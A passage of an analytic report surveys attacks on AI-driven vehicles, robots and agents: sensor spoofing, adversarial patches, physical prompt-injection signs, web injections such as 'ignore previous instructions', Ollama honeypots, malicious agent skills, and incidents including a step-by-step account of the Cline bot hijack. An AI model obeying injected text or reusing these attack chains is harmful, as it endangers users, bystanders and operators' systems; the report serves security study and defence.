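Some newer lidars are designed to recognise their own pulses, so Sato and colleagues designed a stronger attack for them. It hid the pedestrian every time at distances over 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, it hid the pedestrian only half the time, and the detection software missed the pedestrian about as often without any attack, so the result at that range shows no clear effect.

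They also attacked a small development vehicle that drove itself using Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car at 5 km/h. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when it stopped for a wall that existed only in the false lidar data, and it stayed there throughout the attack. The false wall required a lidar with a predictable firing pattern, and many newer models randomise theirs.

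The equipment is expensive, and it can follow a car only on a flat, straight road. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a cheaper approach that uses mirrors to make objects appear or disappear, which also caused dangerous driving decisions in Autoware. Attackers can also target the car's estimate of its position. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false lidar data caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, greater than the width of a typical traffic lane.

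### False satellite positions

Civilian GPS signals have no encryption or authentication, and they are weak by the time they reach the ground. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that a receiver will lock on to a stronger fake signal. In a "carry-off" attack, the attacker first matches the real signals and then slowly raises the power until the receiver follows the fake ones. The attacker can then move the reported position gradually, avoiding a sudden jump that might reveal the attack.

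Experts disagree somewhat about how hard spoofing is. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey, cites work that spoofed receivers quite easily with cheap radio equipment and public software. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026), which describes a test set-up with a car and similar equipment, cites a catalogue of attack methods that rates carry-off attacks as highly unlikely because of the knowledge and materials they require. Both could be right, since broadcasting a false position takes less skill than the smooth takeover in a carry-off attack.

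The size of the error that causes harm depends on the machine. A single drone can usually tolerate a position error of up to ten metres, and many defences ignore errors that small because they look like normal GPS inaccuracy. In a swarm, each drone adjusts its flight to its neighbours, so the same error in one drone can cause a collision between others.

Some studies of cars involve no radio attack. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) edits the coordinates in recorded drives, for example to make a moving car appear stationary. This is a reasonable way to test a detector, but it doesn't show that anyone could take over the car's receiver in traffic.

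### An umbrella that draws in drones

Some consumer drones can follow a person automatically. The tracking model draws a box around the person in the camera image, and the drone moves to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make a drone's tracking model lock on to a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. They tested three commercial drones in ten flights each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within nine metres, close enough to catch with a net gun, in six flights. In three flights it came within six metres, the range at which an earlier attack could fool a drone's cameras with projected light. It never came close enough to crash. The lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir normally follow from about two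 metres. The Neo came within half a metre in six flights and the HoverAir in eight.

Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones. The attack is still one of the more practical in this field, because the person being followed only has to open an umbrella. Some people who use it may not be criminals, since the drone could belong to a stalker.

### Written signs that a model obeys

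A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers have used these models as planners, asking the model what the vehicle should do next and passing its answer to ordinary control software. The model receives any writing the camera captures along with the operator's request, so a poster can carry an indirect prompt injection.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches for effective wording for a sign, then adjusts the sign's colours and other visual features. The attacker needs to know the vehicle's instructions to its model and be able to query the model, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. In a simulator, a drone that had to make an emergency landing always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. After the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on the dangerous roof, the drone went there in 92% of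 runs.

They also tested a small robot car whose model had to decide whether to stop for an obstacle ahead. A printed sign on the obstacle changed GPT-4o's answer to "proceed" 88% of the time, and a sign to one side did so 93% of the time. For InternVL, an open model, the rates were 54% and 42%. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly answered "proceed" 4% of the time and InternVL 17%. GPT-4o's answers sometimes included a warning that the car might crash but still followed the sign. These rates are based on the models' answers to photographs, not on actual collisions.

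A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In a landing test on still images, well-chosen words on a plain sign fooled GPT-4o 26% of the time, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours fooled it 6% of the time. Combining the best words and colours raised the rate to 73%.

Simple notes can also work without optimisation. For *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed 20 notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to put fruit in a blue basket. They showed photographs of the table to three models and asked each for a plan. The notes worked 27% of the time on GPT-4o, 29% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% on Qwen3-VL. A note worded as an operator's override worked 80% of the time on average, while labels such as "Default fruit basket" never worked. GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the operator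 stated the sorting rule explicitly, partly because this gave the notes a rule to replace.

Ignoring all writing would stop these attacks but would make many machines less useful. When Samarakoon and colleagues blanked out the text in their photographs, no attack worked, but a robot with that protection couldn't read a medicine label. On the road, ignoring text could be dangerous. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that turned right because of a billboard and, in another example, drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. A safe vehicle has to work out which writing to obey, and a coding agent faces the same problem when it reads a bug report.

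### Patterns that disable robot arms

Some newer robots use a single model to turn camera images and a written request directly into movements. These models are vulnerable to printed patterns that contain no words. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), researchers placed an 18-centimetre square patch in view of a real arm's camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

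Making a robot take an action the attacker chose in advance is harder than making it fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) did this with a patch that made a real robot arm move to a chosen position and stay still until the researchers removed the patch. On a standard set of robot tasks, the patch succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker had full access to the model and 79% of the time without full access. But a harmless patch also counted as a success in 40% of cases, so the attack explains only part of the 79%.

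*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) points out that smoothing a physical robot's movements reduces the effect of brief errors in its decisions, but the paper's patch still made a real robot fail every task tested.

### Flaws in robots' ordinary software

Security researchers have found serious flaws, unrelated to AI, in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the company's G1 humanoid. Its owner connects it to Wi-Fi by sending the network's name and password over Bluetooth. An attacker within range can put commands in those fields, and the robot runs them with full control of its system. The encryption doesn't prevent this, because every unit uses the same keys. Running input as commands is the same kind of mistake as SQL injection, and programmers know how to fix it.

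*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found a fixed encryption key in the Bluetooth set-up of another Unitree robot, the four-legged Go2. After set-up, the robot sends video and receives movement commands over a wireless link, so an intruder on that link could probably watch through the camera and steer the robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that Unitree humanoids shared login credentials and that one of their connections did not check the server's identity, so someone positioned between the robot and the server might be able to change the robot's commands.

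*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, says that the Bluetooth flaw affects the Go2, G1, H1 and B2 product lines. It also raises the possibility that a hijacked robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. The older Go1 had a backdoor that allowed remote surveillance without a password. By contrast, the survey says many people in the field regard Boston Dynamics' Spot as a security benchmark.

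These flaws are more severe than most attacks on a robot's AI. A printed patch affects a robot only while the patch is in its camera's view, and usually just makes the robot fail at its task. Someone who exploits the Bluetooth flaw controls the whole robot, including its sensors and motors, and can use the same method on every vulnerable unit. In the profit formula, p is close to 1, and the attacker doesn't need to develop a new pattern for each model. However, the manufacturer can fix the flaw with an update, whereas retraining a model may only make it harder to fool. Until a robot gets that update, its wireless connection is probably a bigger danger than its AI.

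### Which results apply to machines in use

| Study | Target | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four production cars | Car-park roof, 8 km/h, from about 50 m | 2 of 30 combinations hid a sign |
| Ma and colleagues | Two production cars | Ten drives per scenario | Fake sign displayed in 97% of drives |
| Xie and colleagues | DJI Mini 4 Pro | Real flights, from 12 m | Came within 9 m in 6 of 10 flights |
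| Sato and colleagues | Lidar on a car with a human driver | Private road, 60 km/h, from about 110 m | Pedestrian hidden at least 96% of the time until 20 m away |
| Sato and colleagues | Development vehicle running Autoware | Private road, 5 km/h | Hit an inflatable car |
| Burbano and colleagues | Drone guided by a vision-language model | Simulator | Chose the unsafe roof in 92% of runs |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Three models planning for a robot arm | Photographs | 5% to 29% success |

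The results for production cars, consumer drones and Unitree robots apply most directly to machines in use, because researchers attacked the products themselves. The car results concern sign displays, so they provide little information about self-driving cars, but they suggest that manufacturers should worry more about fake signs than about hidden ones.

The lidar experiments are the closest evidence for robotaxis. They show that an attacker can reach the sensor at normal road speeds, but not that a robotaxi would crash, because the Autoware vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone and a robotaxi's cameras or radar might still detect the hidden car. Sato and colleagues doubt that extra sensors are enough defence, but they acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own protections.

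Making a robotaxi stop is a more plausible attack than making it hit someone, because a false obstacle may need to appear for only a few frames. But a vandal has little reason to buy lasers to create one, since pranksters can disrupt a robotaxi service just by ordering cars.

The experiments with written signs mostly show that a model can be fooled. They matter for a fleet only if a vision-language model makes decisions for its vehicles without an independent check. This could already be true of some drones, since Burbano and colleagues note that several commercial controllers can run such models. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at resisting signs, as they are at resisting injected text. A more useful test would put current models in complete vehicles, with all other sensors and safety checks switched on.

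## What monitoring of live systems shows about attackers' interest

Most public monitoring of attacks on AI covers places that outsiders can see, such as web pages, servers left open to the internet and marketplaces for agent add-ons. It reveals little about the emails that reach a bank's internal agent or the files in a company's private code repositories.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Khodayari and colleagues made the most thorough count of prompt injection on the web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676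 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of these injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied, such as job adverts. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts, where a stranger can plant text on someone else's site.

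Many of the people who wrote the injections were defending their content. About 4,100 injections were instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. About 1,500 promoted something, such as a product or a job candidate. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to disrupt whatever was reading the page, usually by asking for junk. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive, though a site owner who feeds junk to a scraper may consider it self-defence. Some injections belong to more than one group. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

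About 95% of the injections came from 54 templates. The most common template, a request for random numbers, accounts for 3,504 injections. About 87% of the injections were invisible to someone viewing the page. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display.

To test whether the injections work, the researchers gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models reading plain text, a format that removes the clues that a passage was hidden. It was 0.2% for raw server responses, but about a quarter of those trials ended in errors because the input was too long for the model, which partly explains the low rate. The models had no tools, so the trials didn't test whether an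 agent would send money or run a command.

Injections often stay online a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. This figure can't show how much the total grew over the year, because the researchers looked back only from pages that still had an injection in October 2025 and so missed any that had disappeared before then. Some injections do disappear quickly. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone, in some cases because a listing had expired.

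The count is a minimum because the search could miss injections in unusual wording, other languages, images or pages behind a login. An attacker could also show the injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to the archive's crawler, so this method is most likely to miss the most careful attackers.

### Growth in malicious pages and attempts at payment fraud

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google also searched Common Crawl, but it repeated the search on several monthly editions. Its Gemini model sorted the matches by intent, and people checked the results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google didn't publish the number of cases, so the rise is hard to interpret. It could easily be chance if the count went from 50 to 66, but not if it went from 5,000 to 6,600. Most of the malicious pages looked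 like pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the stronger data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Security companies have found more threatening examples. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases from the team's web page data. Four tried to make an agent spend money. One told it to send $5,000 through PayPal, and the others told it to buy running shoes, take out a subscription or make a donation. The most elaborate page was a scam advert for military-style glasses, with 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in real use.

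*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's report for the security company Forcepoint, lists two attempts to obtain payments. One is the same $5,000 request, on a site that Unit 42 also lists, so adding the two reports together would count it twice. Neither report names a victim. Some of the ten pages in Sewani's report look harmless, although Sewani treats them all as evidence that attackers are using prompt injection as a weapon. One page contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another contains an instruction to fill summaries with the word "cows". A third contains a demand for a secret key but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may belong to a puzzle.

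These findings are compatible because the studies looked at different things. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections are rare and seldom aimed at theft. Google measured growth in one category, which can grow by a third while injections overall remain rare and seldom aimed at theft. Unit 42 and Sewani collected examples, which show that somebody has written instructions to take money from payment agents, but not how many people are doing so.

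The studies also rate and count injections differently. Unit 42 rates severity by the harm an injection would do if it worked, so an order to delete a database is "critical" even on a page that no AI with access to a database is likely to read. One of Sewani's ten payloads is an instruction for AI systems to send users to a particular site and then stop. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 injections with very similar wording, all on one host. If this is the same site, they counted 1,262 cases where Sewani counted one.

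Sewani suggests that the repeated wording points to organised tools. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A simpler explanation is that attackers copy these phrases, since anyone can find them in articles about prompt injection.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy server with no real users, so anyone who contacts it is either scanning the internet or looking for something to attack. Several recent honeypots imitate Ollama, a popular free program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so anyone can use a copy that its owner has made reachable from the internet.

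Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (*OllamaDrama*, 2026) ran four such decoys for 84 days, from late June to September 2026. They recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information such as the software version or the available models. Most prompts were trivial, such as multiplying 7 by 8, which is a simple way to check that a real model is answering.

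A small minority of visitors went further and tried to read password files and cloud login details, install software that mines cryptocurrency, and plant models that show users requests for bitcoin. Some tried to make the model read files or use other tools, as an agent would. The decoys recorded no indirect prompt injection, but this is weak evidence about how common it is, because they had no working model and didn't read web pages or emails.

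GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its own Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. According to SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign*, 80,469 of these sessions (88%) took place in the 12 days from 28 December to 8 January.

One of the two campaigns GreyNoise identified used server-side request forgery to make the decoys contact an outside address. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes the same method in three weeks of data from spring 2026. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that the campaign GreyNoise identified used a ProjectDiscovery service that tells the sender when a server has made the forged request. Legitimate security testers also use that service, so some of the apparent attackers may have been researchers.

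The GreyNoise study's total can't be compared directly with the later study's, which is about three times as large, because GreyNoise counted sessions, which can each contain many requests, and ran different decoys. Totals can vary widely even within one study. One of Elzer and colleagues' cloud decoys received 156,169 requests, while one at a university received 20,465. A single address sent one decoy 63,690 requests, so a few persistent machines can account for much of a total.

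### Open servers and stolen access

Estimates of how many real Ollama servers are open to strangers also vary. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 over 293 days, while LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,269 in February 2026. SentinelLABS counted every host it saw, including the 36% it saw only once, whereas LeakIX counted hosts that were open at roughly the same time. SentinelLABS also identified a persistent core of 23,000 hosts, which is much closer to LeakIX's figure.

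These figures count opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. They matter because 48% of the hosts SentinelLABS observed advertised the ability to call tools, which may let an intruder reach files or other software as well as generate text.

Attackers also want the computing power itself. In "LLMjacking", criminals use someone else's AI service and leave the owner to pay. The security company Sysdig, which introduced the term in 2024, estimated that an attack using stolen cloud logins could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The Hacker News (2026) describes a criminal service that the security company Pillar Security calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The service scans the internet for open AI servers, tests the quality of their answers and sells access to them.

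The arithmetic questions sent to Elzer and colleagues' decoys would suit the testing step. The decoys also received 172 instructions to pose as one of two more capable models. A reseller passing off a cheap model as an expensive one would have reason to send these, although the study doesn't identify the senders. A resale market is important evidence for the profit model because it lets attackers make money from access without stealing from the victim's bank account or wallet.

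Decoys can't detect the theft of a company's access key for a commercial model, because the thief sends requests straight to the provider, where they may look like the customer's own. The provider can best estimate how often this happens. Public evidence comes mainly from individual cases, so it can't show whether these thefts are growing faster than the number of customers.

### Malicious add-ons

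An attacker can reach many agents at once by publishing a malicious skill. In February 2026 the security company Koi disclosed a campaign, later known as ClawHavoc, on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the campaign's skills stole AI access keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and data from crypto wallets. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

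Most of the attacks used ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% included instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

Researchers disagree widely about what share of skills is malicious. In the table, the figures for Koi and Bitdefender, another security company, come from *ASTELD* (2026). The other figures come from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

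| Count | Date | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 from two other registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi | Around the start of February 2026 | 2,857 from ClawHub | 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender | After Koi's audit | More than 10,700 from ClawHub | More than 824 | About 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | April 2026 | 66,157 from ClawHub | 627 | 0.95% |

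The standard of proof explains some of the variation. Liu and colleagues first flagged 4,287 skills by analysing their text and code. When they ran these in a closed environment, 762 did something suspicious, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. Counting every flagged skill as malicious would have given a share of 4.4%. A skill can also be dangerous because it is badly written, without being an attack. Zhao and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found at least one security issue in 1,467 of 3,984 skills but confirmed malicious content in only 76.

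The size of the marketplace also changed quickly. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an estimate from Cisco that more than 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of ClawHub. Bitdefender found a similar number among many more skills, so the share was about 8%.

Two accounts had published 88% of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed in April. One of them, "hightower6eu", accounted for 354, and *ASTELD* attributes the same number to that account in the February campaign, so more than half of the April total seems to be an old campaign counted again. By mid-July, everything from the two accounts was gone, and only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable in the marketplace's records.

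None of these counts measures how many agents installed a malicious skill. The ClawHavoc attackers inflated their skills' download figures to make them look popular, so those figures aren't a reliable measure of installations either.

### Interference with satellite navigation

The best official records for autonomous systems concern interference with satellite navigation and come mostly from aviation. The Swedish Transport Agency received 733 reports of interference between January and late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. Pilots who have heard about the problem are probably more likely to report it, which may explain part of the increase.

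The International Air Transport Association, an airline industry body, counted about 430,000 cases of jamming (drowning out the signal) and spoofing worldwide in 2024, up from about 260,000 in 2023. Air passenger traffic grew by about 10% over the same period, so more flying can't explain most of the rise.

This interference seldom targets AI specifically. Much of it comes from military transmitters near conflict zones and is often intended to confuse drones and missiles. It affects every unprotected receiver in range, so an airliner with human pilots can lose track of its position, as a delivery drone can. The records show that autonomous machines have to cope with false signals, but not that anyone wants to attack their AI. They also show little about robotaxis, which drive on city streets and have other ways to check their position.

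### Whether adoption attracts attacks

The number of attacks that researchers record depends on three quantities:

recorded attacks = N × a × d

The recorded total of attempted attacks is N × a × d, where N is the number of AI systems in use, a is the average number of attempts against each one, and d is the share of attempts that researchers detect and publish. If N doubles and d rises by half while a stays the same, the recorded total triples. The claim that adoption attracts attacks may mean only that the total grows with N. The stronger claim is that a also rises, and this matters more to someone deciding whether to use an agent.

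The weaker claim is well supported. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious ones in a collection they made the following January. Attackers were using the new marketplaces within a few months, helped by weak checks on who could publish. Likewise, a trade in access to open AI servers can exist only if many people run such servers.

Part of the apparent growth must come from more searching and reporting. Google and Forcepoint published their findings in the same week, and several groups have set up Ollama decoys since late 2025. Researchers also tend to study popular products, so finding attacks on Ollama and ClawHub doesn't show that attackers prefer them. A fairer test would be to run decoys of popular and obscure AI software side by side. Elzer and colleagues cite a 20-day study that used decoys of five AI services. That study could be a starting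 point, but the services would also have to be equally easy to attack.

Google's scan is the best evidence for the stronger claim because it applied the same method to the same archive at different times, which keeps d roughly constant. An agent's exposure to web injections depends on what share of the pages it reads are malicious, and a 32% rise in malicious pages probably increases that share. But agents don't choose pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the most popular sites. Without Google's counts, it isn't clear that the rise was larger than chance would produce. The scan also doesn't show that adoption caused the rise, since cheap AI tools for writing malicious pages could have had the same effect.

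The figures for add-ons suggest the opposite. ClawHub had about 23 times as many skills in Zhao and colleagues' April snapshot as in Koi's audit, but less than twice as many confirmed malicious ones, so their share fell from 12% to about 1%. This is weak evidence that attackers lost interest, because the detection methods differed and the marketplace had removed some skills. It does show that a platform can grow quickly without a rise in its share of malicious add-ons.

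Attacks can become more frequent for reasons other than the use of AI. Incidents of navigation interference per flight clearly rose, but the main reasons were military, and the attacks would probably have increased without any AI in the aircraft.

Honeypots are the only source here that can show the number of attempts per server, because researchers know exactly how many decoys they ran. The four decoys run by Elzer and colleagues received an average of 866 requests each per day. Most of those requests were harmless probes, and the figure covers a single summer and only servers without a password, not coding agents or payment agents. Running the same decoys every year would show whether attempts per open server rise as more people install the software.

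No dataset described here gives the number of attempted attacks per deployed agent. Companies that run agents could calculate it, because they know how many tasks their agents perform and how many suspected injections their filters catch. Even an imperfect figure, such as suspected injections per million tasks, would be more useful than another count of malicious web pages, provided the company kept its filter the same or reported when it changed the filter.

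## Attacks that have been documented

Most of the attempts researchers have recorded on live systems were crude, and many had no victim. A smaller number of attacks reached real users or money. In some of these, the attacker fooled a model, while in others the attacker used a stolen password and AI was involved only because the victim made or used an AI product. The largest loss blamed on hijacked AI agents probably didn't involve them.

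### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that has announced five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its makers set up a bot to answer new bug reports on GitHub. The bot used Claude Opus 4.5 and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot by filing a report, and the software pasted the report's title straight into the model's prompt.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed the problem the same month. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes an issue title that looks like an error message and contains an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. Installing the package automatically runs a script inside it before the model can read the script. Khan tried this on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude installed the package every time.

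That result is surprising because Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to hijack in the public competition described earlier. But a model's average resistance can be a poor guide to how it handles one well-chosen request. A request to install a package is harder to recognise as an attack than a request to leak a password, because coding agents install packages routinely.

Taking over the bot wasn't enough to publish anything, since its own GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write on bug reports. The way around this was a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that automated jobs can reuse them. Cline's bot shared its cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker running commands through the bot could:

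1. fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which made GitHub delete the files that had gone unused the longest
2. put doctored files in their place
3. wait for the nightly job to load the doctored files and run them
4. copy the job's publishing tokens, which are passwords for releasing software.

The tokens for the nightly version also worked for the main version. Until November 2025, a few weeks before Cline set up its bot, GitHub cleared overfull caches only once a day, which would have made the same trick much harder.

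Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up by email and with a direct message to its chief executive. Nobody dealt with the report. On 9 February Khan published the details, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

An attacker had probably already broken in by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted bug report from 28 January whose title contained an injection copied from tests Khan had run in a public repository. The attacker closed the report about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error". Khan had also seen failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that a tampered cache can cause. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The unauthorised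 release did happen then, but the recovered report places the break-in almost two weeks before the disclosure. Bargury investigated with the help of an AI agent, which may raise doubts about the findings, but the report itself comes from a public archive of GitHub activity.

On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working publishing credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered the next day that it had revoked all of them. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, which let the attacker use the one he had stolen. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), staff had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens and didn't list the exposed one.

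At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was a line that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. It stayed available for about eight hours, and users and automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

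Cline calls the payload benign and says nobody accessed user data. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install on someone's computer without permission, because it keeps running in the background with access to files, passwords and the command line. Likhith also points to a critical flaw in older versions, but this matters less because the added line installed the latest version, which should have had the fix. The attacker doesn't seem to have used OpenClaw for anything. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter showing off, partly because the same account had just tried a different attack on a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters.

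The damage could easily have been worse, because the nightly job also held the tokens for Cline's code-editor extension, which many developers update automatically. Cline had properly revoked those tokens on 9 February, but they had been exposed for weeks before that.

The attacker's prompt injection very likely worked, although SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how he got the token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says only that the actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. The injected bug report, the failures in the nightly job and the later use of an npm token fit this explanation well, but no public log shows Claude following the instructions in that particular report. The later steps were familiar. Snyk compares the case with an attack on the Ultralytics AI library in December 2024, in which attackers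 got into a release pipeline through a badly configured GitHub job that did not involve a language model.

### PromptMink

The people behind PromptMink advertised malicious software and waited for agents or their owners to choose it, whereas the Cline attacker told a model what to install. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), written for the security company ReversingLabs, describes the campaign. ReversingLabs traced more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, starting in September 2025.

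The packages came in two layers. The bait packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, so an agent that read their code carefully would have found nothing wrong. Each one listed many dependencies, most of them popular and harmless, and a few of them malicious. Anyone who installed a bait package also got the malicious ones.

This arrangement also made the campaign hard to stop, because the attackers could replace the malicious package without losing whatever reputation the bait had built up. When npm removed one malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers released a copy under a new name the same day and pointed their bait at it. They did much the same on 20 November, when another security company published a report on part of the campaign.

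The first malicious packages searched a project for configuration files, which often contain passwords and wallet keys, and sent them to the attackers. Later versions hid the code inside large program files, which language models can't easily read. By March 2026 the malware was also copying whole projects and adding the attackers' SSH key to victims' computers so that the attackers could log in later. The attackers seem to have written much of the malware with AI. One package's documentation still contained a chatbot's offer to "also obfuscate the README a bit".

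Pezo found two projects that had added one of the bait packages. In January 2026 a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency and that the package had a function it needed. The second project, an autonomous crypto trading agent, added the same package on 28 February in a code change that listed Claude Opus as co-author. The malware could then steal the credentials that protected users' wallets. It is unclear how much money, if any, the attackers took.

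Pezo suspects that AI agents were the real targets, because the attackers published so many packages and boasted at length in the documentation about how well they worked. This is plausible but hard to prove, since people read documentation too. The co-authored change doesn't settle it either, because a developer may have told Claude which package to use. The argument I find most convincing is that attackers can test a description on the same coding agent their victims use and rewrite it until the agent picks their package, which they can't do with a human developer.

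ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group known for infecting programmers' computers through fake job interviews. Its evidence includes the group's usual hosting service, similar web addresses for receiving stolen data, the focus on cryptocurrency, and months of work on single packages. Another group could imitate some of these habits, but the malware's overlap with other North Korean campaigns strengthens the attribution.

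If an agent did choose the bait, it was fooled without prompt injection. The documentation advertised a product with a hidden defect but contained no orders to the agent. PromptMink is therefore closer to the fake news that misled trading agents than to the injected title in Cline's bug report.

Attackers have also used victims' AI agents after getting in by other means. Snyk describes malicious packages from August 2025 connected with the developer tool Nx. Once running on a victim's computer, they started the victim's own copy of Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q with its permission checks switched off and used it to look for secrets to steal.

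### The fake Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, could download a version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension that contained a backdoor. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported the next day that the official extension had been compromised and that the backdoored version was on Open VSX, a public registry that supplies extensions to Cursor's marketplace.

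Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* said instead that the attacker had put the malware directly on the servers that store copies of extensions for Cursor's users. It said the malware was never on Open VSX and Anthropic hadn't published it. Cursor's version is more believable, since the company had access to its own systems and blamed them for the incident.

The attack started when Fireworks, a supplier that trains and runs AI models, exposed the access key to data Cursor had shared with it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was allowed to use for training models. A small number of these records still contained passwords and other credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found old source code, customer support conversations and more credentials, one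 of which let him replace the extension.

The fake copy was the genuine extension with 66 lines of code added at the start. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the added code sent details of the computer to the attacker, added his SSH key to the list of keys that could log in, and tried to open a connection for him to log in through. Most of these logins would have failed, because the code also had to switch on the computer's remote-login service, and the extension normally didn't have the administrator rights to do that. The key and the background scripts stayed on the machine even if the user removed the extension.

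The extension was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor took its marketplace offline, rebuilt it, and got the attacker's server shut down. It last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked that attempt. Some session records were also exposed for fewer than 0.05% of users.

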